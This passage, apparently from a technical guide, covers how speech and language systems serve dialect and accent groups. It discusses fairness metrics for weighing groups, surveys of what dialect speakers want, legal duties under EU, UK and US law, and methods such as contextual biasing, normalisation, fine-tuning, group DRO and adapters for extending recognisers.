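Christensen and colleagues propose deriving the boundary from data instead. Their method treats each recorded set of operating conditions as a point, draws a region around it, and shrinks any region that extends too far towards conditions known to be outside the range. This can capture connections that no expert thought to write down. The method would be harder to apply to language, because accent has no units, unlike speed or altitude. A team that used its logs as the data would also leave out people who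 had already given up on the system.

Even naming the varieties can be difficult. The German dialects of South Tyrol, in northern Italy, have no code of their own in the international standard for language names, so catalogues of language data include them under Bavarian (Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi, 2026, *Versteasch du mi?*). A system that does well on Bavarian may not do well on South Tyrolean, and this is hard to find out without a separate label. Several chatbots answered yes when Platzgummer asked them in dialect, "Do you understand me?", but that is weak evidence that they could handle a real request.

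### Weighing one group against another

A team that can improve support for only one variety has to compare groups of different sizes. In *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021) introduced a measure that makes explicit how much weight a group's size gets. They designed it to compare whole languages but also used it to compare varieties of the same language. For example, they found that question-answering systems were about 10% less useful to speakers of Coastal Swahili in Tanzania than to Swahili speakers in Kenya.

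The measure has two parts. Utility is the system's performance for a group divided by the best possible performance. Demand is the group's weight, which depends on its number of speakers and on a number τ (tau) that the person using the measure chooses:

demand = (speakers in the group)^τ / Σ (speakers in each group)^τ

The overall score adds up the groups:

*M*_τ = Σ (demand × utility)

A score of 0 means that nobody benefits, and a score of 1 means that the technology works perfectly for every group. When τ is 1, every person counts equally, so a group with twice as many speakers has twice the weight. When τ is 0, every group counts equally, whatever its size. Values in between give larger groups more weight, but less than in proportion to their size.

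Suppose 70% of a call centre's callers speak General US English, 20% Indian English and 10% Scottish English. The recogniser's word error rates (WERs) for these groups are 5.0%, 10.3% and 11.1%, the same as the larger Qwen3-ASR model's in AppTek's call-centre test. If utility is one minus WER, the groups' utilities are 0.950, 0.897 and 0.889.

At τ = 1, the score is 0.7 × 0.950 + 0.2 × 0.897 + 0.1 × 0.889 = 0.933.

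At τ = 0, the score is (0.950 + 0.897 + 0.889) / 3 = 0.912.

The table shows how much three possible improvements would add to the score.

| Improvement | Gain at τ = 1 | Gain at τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Indian English from 10.3% to 5.0% | 0.0106 | 0.0177 |
| Scottish English from 11.1% to 5.0% | 0.0061 | 0.0203 |
| General US English from 5.0% to 3.0% | 0.0140 | 0.0067 |

If the centre wants to cut the error rate to 5.0% for one of the two accents the system handles less well, it should choose Indian English at τ = 1, because it has twice as many speakers among the callers as Scottish English. At τ = 0 it should choose Scottish English, because its error rate is slightly higher. The choice changes at a τ of about 0.2. But at τ = 1, the best option in the table is to cut the error rate for General US callers from 5.0% to 3.0%, although the system already serves them best.

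No measurement can show which value of τ is right, because the choice depends on whether people or groups should count equally. Song, Cui and colleagues (2023) set τ at 0.4 to rank the world's most under-served languages in *GlobalBench*, choosing it as a compromise rather than deriving it from a principle. At 0.4, the call centre would still put Indian callers ahead of Scottish ones.

The choice matters much more globally, because some languages have a million times as many speakers as others. In Blasi and colleagues' results, a τ near 1 favours populous languages such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which current technology already serves fairly well. Intermediate values favour languages such as Amharic and Yoruba, which have many speakers but are poorly served by technology. Values near 0 favour small languages such as North Sami and Warlpiri. For programs that pick out names in text,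 Song and colleagues calculated a score of 0.4489 at τ = 1 and 0.0067 at τ = 0.

At τ = 0, the result also depends on how the team divides people into groups. If the call centre splits Indian English into three accents with the same error rate, Indian callers get three-fifths of the weight instead of a third. Improving all three accents then adds 0.032, compared with 0.012 for Scottish English, so Indian callers come first again. At τ = 1, this split doesn't change the result.

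The call centre should also be cautious about the order because the WERs for Indian and Scottish speakers differ by only 0.8 points, and AppTek's test had few speakers for each accent. A different set of speakers could reverse the order at τ = 0.

The measure also leaves out cost, harm and other routes, all of which the team recorded. To account for cost, the team has to divide each gain by the cost of achieving it. At τ = 1, Scottish English would be the better investment if improving it cost less than about 57% as much as improving Indian English. The measure also treats a fall in WER from 40% to 35% as equal to a fall from 10% to 5%, although only the second might make the product usable. Blasi and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between measured performance and real benefit may not be linear. A call centre could reduce this problem by measuring utility as the share of calls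 it resolves correctly.

### Who should come first

The simplest argument for serving the most users is that it counts every person equally and does the most good in total for the money. This approach suits products in which an error delays any user by only a few seconds. But it can leave small groups waiting indefinitely, because there may always be a larger group that is cheaper to help. In the call centre, it favours the callers who already experience the fewest errors.

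Someone who wants to help the worst off would start with Scottish callers, however few they are, on the grounds that an improvement matters more to people whose calls often fail than to people whose calls nearly always succeed. Setting τ to 0 does not express this view, because it gives small groups more weight even when the system serves them well. But helping the worst off can require almost unlimited spending. If one caller in 10,000 has speech that no current recogniser can transcribe, this principle gives that caller priority over everyone else, even if a receptionist could take the call. The principle is more reasonable if the team first considers what other ways callers have to get help.

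A related aim is to make performance more equal. Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, supplement the score from Blasi and colleagues with the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. The coefficient is 0 when a system performs equally well in every language and approaches 1 when it works in only one. For the call centre it is 0.015 if the team calculates it from utility and 0.154 if it uses error rates, so the team has to report which it used. The coefficient also improves if the service gets worse for General US callers, so it is best used only alongside a measure of overall performance.

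Khanuja and colleagues use the two measures to divide a budget for labelled training examples between languages. They first estimate how much training on each language would improve performance in all the others. Their program then allocates the budget step by step, each time choosing the language that would do most to increase the overall score and reduce inequality. The two aims have equal weight by default, but the user can change this, so a person still has to make the ethical choice of how to balance them.

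Another approach is to require a minimum level of performance for every group. A buyer can write this into a contract and check it without having to agree on a value of τ. The call centre's system already meets a WER limit of 12%, but it would miss a limit of 10% for both Indian and Scottish callers. A team that sets the limit after seeing its results can easily choose one that its system already meets, so it should base the limit on the harm that errors cause.

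The remaining option is to let the communities decide. They know which errors matter to them and have to live with the results. But after Indian and Scottish callers have each explained what they need, someone still has to decide how to divide one budget between them. Someone also has to decide who speaks for each group.

A team can combine these approaches by starting with a minimum standard based on harm, which protects groups too small to be prioritized by size. Once every group either meets that standard or has another route that works, the team can spend the rest of its budget where it helps the most people for the money. Speakers of each variety should judge what counts as a correct output and have a say in whether the system processes their variety at all.

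### What speakers want

Dialect speakers may not want a machine to speak their dialect to them. In autumn 2023, Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages for *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (2024). The table shows the share who thought each tool would be useful for their dialect.

| Tool | Accepts dialect | Produces dialect |
|---|---|---|
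| Virtual assistant | 71% | 48% |
| Chatbot | 52% | 34% |
| Speech-to-text | 61% (into Standard German) | 58% (into written dialect) |

Speakers generally preferred tools that accept dialect over tools that produce it, and speech tools over text tools. Some worried that a machine would get their dialect wrong. Spellcheckers were unpopular, with 59% against and 25% in favour. Several respondents said their spelling should reflect local speech, and they did not want a program to replace it with an arbitrary standard.

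Preferences varied by region. Among Swiss respondents, 87% wanted virtual assistants that understand dialect. Speakers of Low German, which is officially recognised as a regional language, favoured spellcheckers and chatbots that answer in dialect more than other respondents in Germany and Austria did. So a team that asked only Bavarians would learn little about what Low German speakers want.

The researchers recruited volunteers through social media, mailing lists and dialect societies. The respondents do not represent all dialect speakers, and about a third were active in preserving their dialect. Excluding these activists hardly changed the order of the preferred tools. The survey asked whether a tool would be useful, not whether respondents would use it themselves.

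Platzgummer and colleagues report that an estimated 300,000 people in South Tyrol use the local dialects as their main everyday language, but hardly anyone has studied what these speakers want from language technology. Speakers generally consider themselves proficient in Standard German, so the researchers expect many to use it with machines. The researchers know of one project that began with a request from the community, for software to transcribe and subtitle dialect recordings in Standard German. Additional training on dialect reduced Whisper's word error rate from 56% to 12%. The transcripts also help people who do not speak the dialect, and a survey of dialect speakers alone would miss these users.

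Relying on speakers' other languages can have drawbacks even when those languages work well for the task. Most speakers of Southern Kurdish under 50 also speak Persian or Arabic, but Platzgummer and colleagues warn that poor support for Southern Kurdish could push some speakers towards Central Kurdish online and others towards the dominant state language. They see much less risk for South Tyrolean, which is in a stronger position. These are predictions, but they are a reason to ask speakers whether they would mind switching languages, as well as whether they can.

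### Support lists as linguistic policy

Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* that a system's list of supported languages, dialect labels, transcription rules, error thresholds and responses to failure are linguistic policies, even if nobody wrote them as such. For instance, a product that answers unsupported speakers only in English pressures them to speak English. In their view, such choices reproduce colonial hierarchies because the languages that colonial powers imposed later supplied most of the written records and training data.

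Some of the evidence fits this account. Blasi and colleagues found that the approximate economic output of a language's users predicted the number of research papers about it better than the number of users did. But they counted papers rather than products, and the same pattern would appear if researchers followed funding. In either case, poorer language communities get less technology than their numbers would suggest.

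A developer can fairly defend having a support list, because every product has limits and a list is an honest way to describe them. Adding a language that the system transcribes badly would mislead its speakers. But the developer also needs to justify the threshold for inclusion. If a company accepts a 10% error rate for one variety after delaying the launch of another until it reached 5%, it has applied different standards to two groups of speakers, and it should be able to explain why.

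Cost is a more serious objection, since no company can consult speakers of every variety. Cunningham and colleagues set out a minimum audit in five steps:

1. Define the setting, the target varieties and the risk.
2. Build a test set with ordinary requests, specialist vocabulary, code-switching and indirect requests.
3. Appoint fluent speakers of each variety as evaluators, with a technical evaluator and, where the stakes are high, a local expert in the subject.
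4. Label different kinds of failure separately, such as a wrong word, a changed meaning or a lost form of politeness.
5. Let the community evaluators settle disagreements, record their reasons and define what needs repair.

If a community is too small for a large panel, the team should report this and make a narrower claim. Cunningham and colleagues say the proposed audit still needs testing in practice. It also leaves open which variety a team should audit first.

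Platzgummer and colleagues warn that one faction may use a review by local evaluators to dictate what counts as authentic speech. Recruiting evaluators of different ages and from different places should help, and so should recording their disagreements as well as the final vote.

Some communities may not want recognition. Cunningham and colleagues give privacy, cultural rules and resistance to surveillance as reasons. A company could therefore list a variety as unsupported at its speakers' request, even if the technology works. It should record who made the request and when to ask again, because other speakers may disagree.

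Calling a support list a policy is useful because people expect a policy to have an author and reasons. The company can name the person responsible for the list, publish the reasons for each decision and give people a way to challenge it.

### Legal duties

The law sometimes limits the choice. The European Union's AI Act places strict duties on high-risk systems. According to The Next Web, these systems include those that triage emergency patients, but not a phone line that only books appointments.

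Before the amendments of July 2026, Article 10 of the EU AI Act required the training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems to be "relevant" and "sufficiently representative" (quoted in Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*). Article 13 required the instructions for a high-risk system to state its tested accuracy and robustness, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions also had to describe the system's performance for specific groups "when appropriate". A good statement of a system's supported range would include most of this information.

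These duties do not apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a regulation of 8 July 2026 amended the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the current dates. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency triage, apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products under Annex I apply from 2 August 2028.

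The delay was partly due to late technical standards. A high-risk system that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the requirements those standards cover. By October 2026, only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared, so developers still lack an agreed test of whether their data are representative enough.

Platzgummer and colleagues suggest that an AI system in public administration may breach the right to non-discrimination if it fails people who use non-standard varieties. The argument seems strongest where the intended users clearly include dialect speakers. For example, a provider that sold a high-risk speech system for use throughout South Tyrol would find it hard to call its data representative if the data contained only Standard German.

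In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, who can include people with lasting speech difficulties after a stroke. It also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a practice that applies to everyone puts a protected group, such as people of a particular ethnic or national origin, at a disadvantage that the provider cannot justify. A foreign accent may be closely linked to national origin, but a regional accent is not in itself a protected characteristic.

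The NHS Accessible Information Standard is more specific. Since 2016 it has required doctors' surgeries in England to identify, record, flag and meet the communication needs of disabled patients. If a patient is recorded as needing to speak to a person, the surgery should not make them go through an automated line first. The standard does not cover interpreting for patients who speak another language, so the surgery has to provide for its Polish speakers separately.

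In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires public bodies and businesses open to the public to communicate effectively with disabled people, unless this would be an undue burden. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits organisations that receive federal money from discriminating based on national origin, and courts and agencies have applied it to people with limited English. In March 2025, the president revoked an earlier order that had told federal agencies to improve access for this group, but an executive order cannot repeal Title VI. The detailed rules change more often than the statutes, so a team should check the current ones for its sector.

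### A model statement of supported range

The surgery could publish its decisions on its website and read a shorter version to callers. The figures are again invented.

> Our automated line books, changes and cancels appointments. It does not give medical advice. It works in English, on mobiles and landlines, in a quiet place. We tested it in November 2026 with 600 people who have local accents and 300 who have other accents. It made the wrong booking or none for 3% of the first group and 8% of the second. It now reads every booking back to you, which cut the second figure to 2%. If you speak Polish, you can press 2 for an interpreter. If illness or disability affects your speech, you can press 0 for a receptionist, and we can note this on your record so that your calls go straight to a person. The line is unreliable when several people are talking near you, but you can ring from a quieter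 place or press 0 if you cannot move. We have not tested it with children or with callers in moving vehicles. The practice manager is responsible for this list of what the line can handle. We repeat the tests after every software update and at least once a year. If the line does not work for you, you can tell any member of staff, and we will review the list.

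## Extending a system to more varieties and conditions

Extending a speech recogniser to another accent or a noisier setting can take anything from an afternoon's work to months of recording, so it makes sense to try the quickest methods first. Before trying any, a team should check the software around the recogniser, because a badly set voice activity detector can discard speech before the recogniser receives it.

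### Supplying names and jargon

The team can give a recogniser a list of words likely to come up, such as the names of a surgery's doctors and common medicines. The recogniser then favours those words when the audio sounds close to them. Engineers call this contextual biasing.

*How to Recognize New Words* (Huber and Waibel, 2026) compares five systems that accept such a list. Two are versions of Whisper with added parts that process the list. One turns each entry into an extra token that the recogniser can output whole, and the other picks the single entry that best fits each point in the transcript. The remaining three are speech language models, which receive the list in their written prompt. The table gives the error rate on the listed words alone, for YouTube clips that each contained at least one rare word.

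| System | No list | Only the words in the clip | Those words plus 250 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, entries as extra tokens | 48.1% | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| Whisper, best-fitting entry | 48.1% | 16.9% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 56.8% | 24.5% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 51.6% | 5.1% | 27.0% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 60.2% | 4.2% | 27.9% |

The last column is closest to real use, because nobody knows in advance which words a caller will say. The two Whisper versions kept nearly all of their improvement with the longer list, while the speech language models lost much of theirs.

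A list can also add errors. On recordings of company earnings calls, a list of 250 irrelevant words raised the overall word error rate (WER) of the extra-token version from 13.5% to 16.0%. Most of the errors that long lists added in this version were inserted words that nobody had said. Short, relevant lists are therefore better. A surgery with 9,000 patients could look up the caller's phone number and list only the few patients registered under it. With a speech language model, the most likely names should come first, because these models did better on words near the start of the prompt.

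Overall WER shows little of the benefit because listed words made up only about 2% of the words in the YouTube clips. Removing most of the errors on those words lowered the extra-token version's overall WER from 5.8% to 4.9%.

This helps explain why *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (Cochran, Dodson and Nore, 2026) found little benefit from prompts. The tests used a product that transcribes oral history and 10.6 hours of interviews from Skagway, Alaska, on worn cassettes from the 1970s and 80s. The full prompt contained names, a short biography and a list of local terms. With gpt-4o-transcribe, the median change in WER was 0.6 points for the worse, with an interval from −1.1 to +1.0. Repeating the same transcription changed the result by more than the prompt did. Recognition of complete phrases from the list improved slightly, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash, recognition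 of words not on the list got worse. On these tapes, switching between the two services changed WER by a median of 17.8 points, far more than adding the prompt did.

In earlier work, Cochran found that prompts roughly halved the WER of two smaller Whisper models on air-traffic control, where specialist terms make up much of the speech. A team should expect a word list to help more when such terms make up more of its users' speech, and should score the listed words separately.

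### Rewriting the input in standard form

If a product handles standard text well, the team can extend it to a dialect without changing the product itself. They can add a normaliser, which rewrites dialect as standard text before the product processes it. Ta, Dinh and Nguyen (2026), in *ViDia2Std*, trained models to do this for Vietnamese, using 13,657 sentence pairs based on Facebook comments. One of their dialect examples means "My wife doesn't know you". Google Translate rendered it as "Cause I don't know you" and Claude Sonnet 4 as "I don't know what you're saying", but both translated the standard version correctly. Normalising dialect comments raised a sentiment classifier's accuracy from 51% to 62%. However, it also made the classifier mislabel 80 comments that it had previously labelled correctly, about 5% of the test set.

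A normaliser can reverse the meaning of a sentence. In northern Greek dialects, the article *o* ("the") sounds like "u", which resembles the start of the standard word for "neither". In *Dialect Normalization using Large Language Models and Morphological Rules* (Dimakis, Pavlopoulos and Anastasopoulos, 2025), a language model prompted to standardise the proverb "God and the neighbour" wrote "Neither God nor the neighbour".

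They applied 14 simple spelling rules, based on what linguists know about the dialects, before passing the text to the language model. Three Greek speakers rated how well the output kept the meaning on a scale of 1 to 5. With the rules, GPT-4o's average rose from 4.26 to 4.62 and Llama 3.1-70B's from 2.34 to 3.0, although the Llama prompts also differed in their examples. The raters were not native speakers of all the dialects and may have missed some errors. The main remaining problem was dialect words with no related word in standard Greek, which neither the rules nor the model could work out.

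Even a correct normalisation removes information. Programs that predict a proverb's region from its wording did much worse on normalised text, with the best score falling from 0.33 to 0.13 out of 1. That loss is harmless in a booking system but not in an archive of regional proverbs. Dimakis and colleagues also had to instruct the models to preserve style, because the models tended to treat dialect as informal and produce overly formal text. Normalising can also change meaning, as when it removes habitual *be*. A safer design keeps the original text and passes it to the next step along with the normalised version.

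### Training on altered copies

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, with the right answers unchanged. A program makes the copies, so the method takes little human work. In a much-cited test from Amazon, *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise*, Krone, Sengupta and Mansour (2021) trained the language model BERT on two collections of assistant requests. The model had to classify what the user wanted (intent classification) and mark details such as cities and dates (slot labelling). They then altered the test requests in six ways, including misspellings, abbreviations and synonyms.

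Training on altered copies raised scores on the altered tests by an average of 11.5 points for intents and 17.3 for slots. Most of this gain came from the test that put everything in capitals. BERT's tokeniser broke "WOULD" into "W", "O", "U" and "LD", and intent accuracy on one collection fell from 99.0% to 23.3%. Training on altered copies restored it to 98.8%. Without the capitals test, the average gains are 3.8 points for intents and 4.4 for slots. A team with this problem could instead convert requests to lower case, as long as nothing else in the system needs the capitals.

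The remaining gains were uneven:

- **Misspellings:** training on artificial errors raised slot scores on real ones from 87.0 to 94.3 in the collection of flight requests, close to the 95.6 on clean text.
- **Synonyms:** intent accuracy on flight requests rose from 57.6% to 90.4%. The original training data had little variety, so the model had tied each intent to particular words.
- **Abbreviations:** intent accuracy on flight requests rose only from 86.5% to 88.9%. The altered copies contained just 40% of the abbreviations in the test, which included travel terms such as "tix".
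- **Paraphrases:** translating requests into Chinese and back made almost no difference.

Scores on clean requests changed by between −1.2 and +3.3 points. BERT is old, and current language models handle many of these changes much better. But the abbreviation result fits Han's finding on Korean dialects that models trained on artificial examples mainly learn what the makers put in them.

### Fine-tuning on real recordings

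Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the new variety. It usually helps more than the lower-effort methods when the model's original training data included little of that variety, but someone has to record and transcribe the examples.

The best-known Caribbean result is for Jamaican Patois. For *Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription*, Madden, Stone and colleagues (2025) collected about 42 hours of transcribed songs and fine-tuned four sizes of Whisper. The table gives the lowest WER for each size.

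| Training audio | Tiny | Base | Small | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 79% | 69% | 51% | 40% |
| 35 hours | 73% | 60% | 44% | 34% |
| 40 hours | 70% | 58% | 41% | 30% |

The fall from 89% to 30% that other work often cites for this result compares two different models, Whisper Large without fine-tuning and the smaller Medium with it. The improvement is still large, since even the fine-tuned Tiny beat Large without fine-tuning. The recordings are songs with instruments, so results for conversation could be better or worse. The paper also doesn't say whether clips of the same song could appear in both the training and the test data, and such overlap would inflate the results.

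Madden and colleagues fitted a formula to these results:

WER = 158.06 × *M*^(−0.255) × *D*^(−0.269)

Here *M* is the number of parameters in the model, *D* is the hours of training audio, and WER is a fraction, so 0.30 means 30%. Medium has about 769 million parameters. With 40 hours of audio, the formula gives a WER of 32%, close to the measured 30%.

Doubling the data cuts WER by about 17% (a factor of 2^(−0.269)), and doubling the model's size cuts it by about 16% (a factor of 2^(−0.255)). *TRIDENT* (Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan, 2025), a design for emergency call centres in the Caribbean, cites the formula as evidence that more data helps more than a larger model. The difference between the two exponents is too small to support that claim.

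The formula also doesn't show that larger models benefited more from the extra data. In the table, going from 20 to 40 hours cut WER by 11% for Tiny, 16% for Base, 20% for Small and 25% for Medium. The formula is based on only three amounts of audio, all between 20 and 40 hours. It implies that cutting Medium's WER from 30% to 10% would need about 60 times as much audio, or 2,400 hours, but that is too far outside the data to be a reliable basis for a budget.

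The benefit of more audio varies by language. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025), Whisper's WER on Luganda fell from 98.9% after fine-tuning on one hour of audio to 20.5% after fine-tuning on 200 hours. That is an average relative reduction of about 19% each time the audio doubled, close to the Patois figure. But WER on Ewe was still above 30% at 100 hours, and for most languages the steepest gains came in the first 50 hours.

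Model size can matter much less than it did for Patois. *Fine-tuning Whisper for Pashto ASR* (2026) used about 113 hours of audio and reports a WER of 27.1% for Whisper Base and 23.4% for Whisper Turbo, which has 11 times as many parameters. If the Patois exponent had held, WER would have fallen to about 15%. The two models had somewhat different training settings, which may explain part of why the improvement was smaller.

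A team can estimate how much more data would help its own system by transcribing a first batch of perhaps 20 hours, fine-tuning on a quarter, half and all of it, and testing each version on the same held-out speakers. If going from half the batch to all of it barely improved accuracy, another 20 hours of the same kind of recording probably won't help much either.

### Dialect data and the speech encoder

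Fine-tuning can change only part of a model. In *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026) tested which parts matter for 20 Japanese dialects. They connected a speech encoder, which turns audio into lists of numbers, to a language model through a small module, then had the combined model translate spoken dialect into English. They defined robustness as the score on dialect divided by the score on standard Japanese, so 1 means no loss.

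Robustness to spoken dialect ranged from 0.64 to 0.78 across four language models when the training data contained no dialect and only the connecting module was trained. For written dialect, the same models ranged from 0.73 to 0.86. Models that did better on written dialect generally did better on spoken dialect too, so a text test is a quick way to narrow down the candidates.

Mizumoto and colleagues then added about 2,500 dialect recordings to roughly three million standard ones. Robustness rose for most dialects, even though the test sentences differed from the training sentences and some of the tested dialects were missing from the training data. Robustness rose further when they also fine-tuned the speech encoder, especially for dialects that had been least robust at first, such as Tsugaru in the far north of Japan's main island. The encoder came from Whisper Large v3, which suggests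 that Whisper's processing of sound loses some of what distinguishes these dialects.

Fine-tuning the encoder required 32 high-end processors instead of 16 and twice as many training steps. The longer training may account for some of the gain. The ratio is also less exact because the standard Japanese recordings were synthetic, while the dialect recordings were of human speakers.

Like other measures of equality, the ratio also improves if the standard score falls, so a team should report both scores alongside it. In this study, adding dialect data changed the standard scores by up to about 0.02 in either direction, with a small improvement on average.

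### Training for the worst-served group

Ordinary training lowers the average loss, a number that measures how far a model's outputs are from the right answers. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, lowers the loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise over θ: max over *g* of *L*_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and *L*_g for the average loss on group *g*, such as speakers with one accent. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced a widely used way to do this. Each group has a weight *q*_g, and the weights add up to 1. A training step has two parts:

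1. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × *L*_g), where η sets how fast the weights move, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
2. Adjust the model's parameters to lower the weighted loss.

Suppose two accents start with weights of 0.5 each, their losses are 1 and 2, and η is 0.1. The first weight becomes 0.5 × 1.105 and the second 0.5 × 1.221, which rescale to 0.475 and 0.525. The second accent therefore counts slightly more in the next adjustment.

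Large models can fit every training example almost perfectly and still do badly on new examples from small groups. Group DRO then has no high training loss to act on. Sagawa and colleagues found that stopping training early helped. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 66.4% with full training to 77.7% with early stopping. Its average accuracy with early stopping was 81.4%, compared with 82.8% for ordinary training.

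In speech recognition, a high loss does not always mean many errors. When recognisers are trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a common method, longer recordings tend to have higher losses. *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) reports that group DRO gave Spanish a large weight because its recordings were long, although it was among the languages the model recognised best. In the two-accent example, if the losses stayed at 1 and 2 for 50 steps, the second accent would have over 99% of the weight and the model would almost stop learning from the first.

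Their version compares batches of similar total length and replaces *L*_g in the update with *L*_g / (*q*_g + α), where α is a small constant. A group that already has a large weight then gets a smaller increase. With α = 0.1, the weights in the example settle at 0.3 and 0.7.

Bartelds and colleagues tested this on sets of six languages, in 14 combinations of data and model. Plain group DRO worsened performance on the worst language in seven combinations and average performance in all 14. CTC-DRO improved performance on the worst language in every combination. The largest improvement cut the character error rate on Cantonese from 97.2% to 51.4%, which is still far too high for most uses.

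Those groups were languages, while *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* used conversations in 26 accents of English. The table shows the WER averaged over accents, with the gap between the best and worst accents in brackets. The combined method adds group DRO to the ordinary loss, along with two penalties meant to stop the model from relying on misleading patterns.

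| Training | Whisper Large | SeamlessM4T Large | SeamlessM4T Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% (114.0) | 65.3% (52.7) | 67.2% (42.5) |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 26.7% (30.1) | 29.4% (43.3) | 40.5% (50.8) |
| Group DRO alone | 33.3% (37.6) | 28.1% (36.0) | 26.8% (38.2) |
| Combined | 24.1% (30.8) | 27.1% (37.6) | 29.0% (29.0) |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning on accented speech. Group DRO alone helped both SeamlessM4T models but gave a higher average WER than ordinary fine-tuning for all five sizes of Whisper. The collection has only 40 hours of speech for 26 accents, so a few speakers could account for some of the smaller differences.

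Group DRO also requires a group label for each speaker. When those labels are missing, a program can cluster recordings that sound alike and use the clusters as groups, according to the survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026). Broscheit and colleagues found that Group DRO did not perform well on voice-assistant requests, but a simpler method, averaging only the largest losses in each batch regardless of who they came from, often improved results on unfamiliar phrasings.

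Trying to make a recogniser ignore accent can make it less accurate. When *ACES* (2026) weakened the information about accent inside a recogniser, WER rose by 0.7 points for Welsh speakers and 0.6 for Malaysian speakers, who already had high error rates, and hardly changed for Americans. The recogniser evidently needs some of the same information to tell words apart.

### Add-on modules for each dialect

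An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that a team trains while leaving the original model unchanged. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common type, trains corrections to some of the model's large tables of numbers. Each correction is the product of two narrow tables. A 1,024 by 1,024 table holds about 1.05 million numbers, while two 1,024 by 16 tables hold about 33,000 in total, or 3% as many.

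Galbraith and colleagues use LoRA in their emergency-call design to adapt Whisper Medium with about 28,000 clips from Caribbean broadcasts, training roughly 0.5% as many parameters as the model has. They have not yet tested the design on real calls. The 26-accent study also trained its models through lightweight adapters, and its results show that adapters can capture much of the benefit of accented data. But it trained one adapter for all the accents together, so it doesn't show whether a separate adapter for each accent would do better.

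If each dialect has a separate adapter, a team can add a dialect without retraining the other adapters. Switching an adapter off restores the original model exactly, so recognition is no worse for speakers of the standard variety. But the system has to know which adapter to use. A wrong guess could make recognition worse than using no adapter, and people who code-switch may need two in one sentence.

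A setting stored in the user's profile does not fully solve this. Galbraith and colleagues cite research suggesting that Caribbean speakers under stress shift from standard English towards creole, so someone who normally speaks standard English to a machine may need the Patois adapter in an emergency such as a flood. When speakers vary this much, one adapter trained on the whole range is probably safer than several narrow ones.

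### Reading bytes instead of tokens

A byte-level model avoids the bad splits that typing errors cause, because it has no fixed list of tokens. It reads the bytes that computers use to store text, one for each unaccented English letter. The misspelling "youneg" has the same five bytes as "young", in the same order, with one added, so the two inputs stay similar.

Byte-level models need more computation because they process longer sequences. English tokens average roughly four letters, so the same message is about four times as long in bytes. Arabic letters take two bytes each and Hindi letters three, which makes the sequences longer still. Newer designs, such as Meta's Byte Latent Transformer from 2024, reduce the computation by grouping bytes into larger patches.

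Processing text as bytes mainly helps a model handle spelling variation. The model still has to learn that "WOULD" and "would" are the same word, because capital and small letters have different bytes. Bytes also don't help it work out what "MS" means in a particular clinic, or make up for a lack of training examples in a rare dialect. Existing models are hard to convert to bytes, so a team usually has to switch to a different model and repeat every test. The switch is hard to justify unless misspellings or unstandardised spelling cause a large share of the errors and simpler remedies have failed.

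### What an improvement can break

Training on a new variety can make a model less accurate on inputs it already handled. Teams usually guard against this by mixing the new examples with plenty of the old ones, as Mizumoto and colleagues did. The team should also decide beforehand how much worse results may get for any supported group, for example a rise of one percentage point in WER, and reject a version that exceeds the limit even if the average improves.

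The worst-served group can change too. In one of Bartelds and colleagues' tests, Korean initially had the highest character error rate, but its rate fell from 34.2% to 27.6%. Khmer's stayed at 31.3% and became the highest. A team that tracked only Korean would have overstated how much the highest error rate had fallen.

A supplier's update to the underlying model can also cause regressions. An adapter adjusts the weights of one particular model, so a new version normally needs a new adapter, and the team has to keep the training recordings to build it. Vocabulary lists and normalisers are easier to reuse, but their effects may change. Where the supplier allows it, the team should stay on a fixed version until the new one passes the tests for every group. It should also transcribe the test set several times with each version, because Cochran and colleagues' repeat runs differed by more than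 the effect they were trying to measure.

### The work that communities do

People whose speech a system handles badly often do much of the work of improving the system. Ta and colleagues paid nine Vietnamese annotators $0.038 per sentence pair, or about $520 for the whole collection. An annotator who finished one pair a minute would earn $2.28 an hour. Dimakis and colleagues relied on unpaid volunteers to rate the Greek proverbs.

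Each additional hour of transcription also lowers the error rate by less. Suppose an hour of audio takes six hours to transcribe. By the Patois formula, going from 40 to 80 hours of audio would take 240 hours of work and lower a WER of 30% to about 25%. Going from 80 to 160 would take another 480 hours and lower it to about 21%, so each percentage point would take more than twice as much work.

A team can reduce this burden by trying all the cheap remedies first and checking whether existing recordings from a neighbouring dialect help. If it still needs new recordings, it should pay a proper hourly wage and budget for the later, less productive hours too. Before recording starts, it should agree with the contributors on whether they will get to use the improved system and who else may use their recordings.

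## Handling inputs outside the supported range

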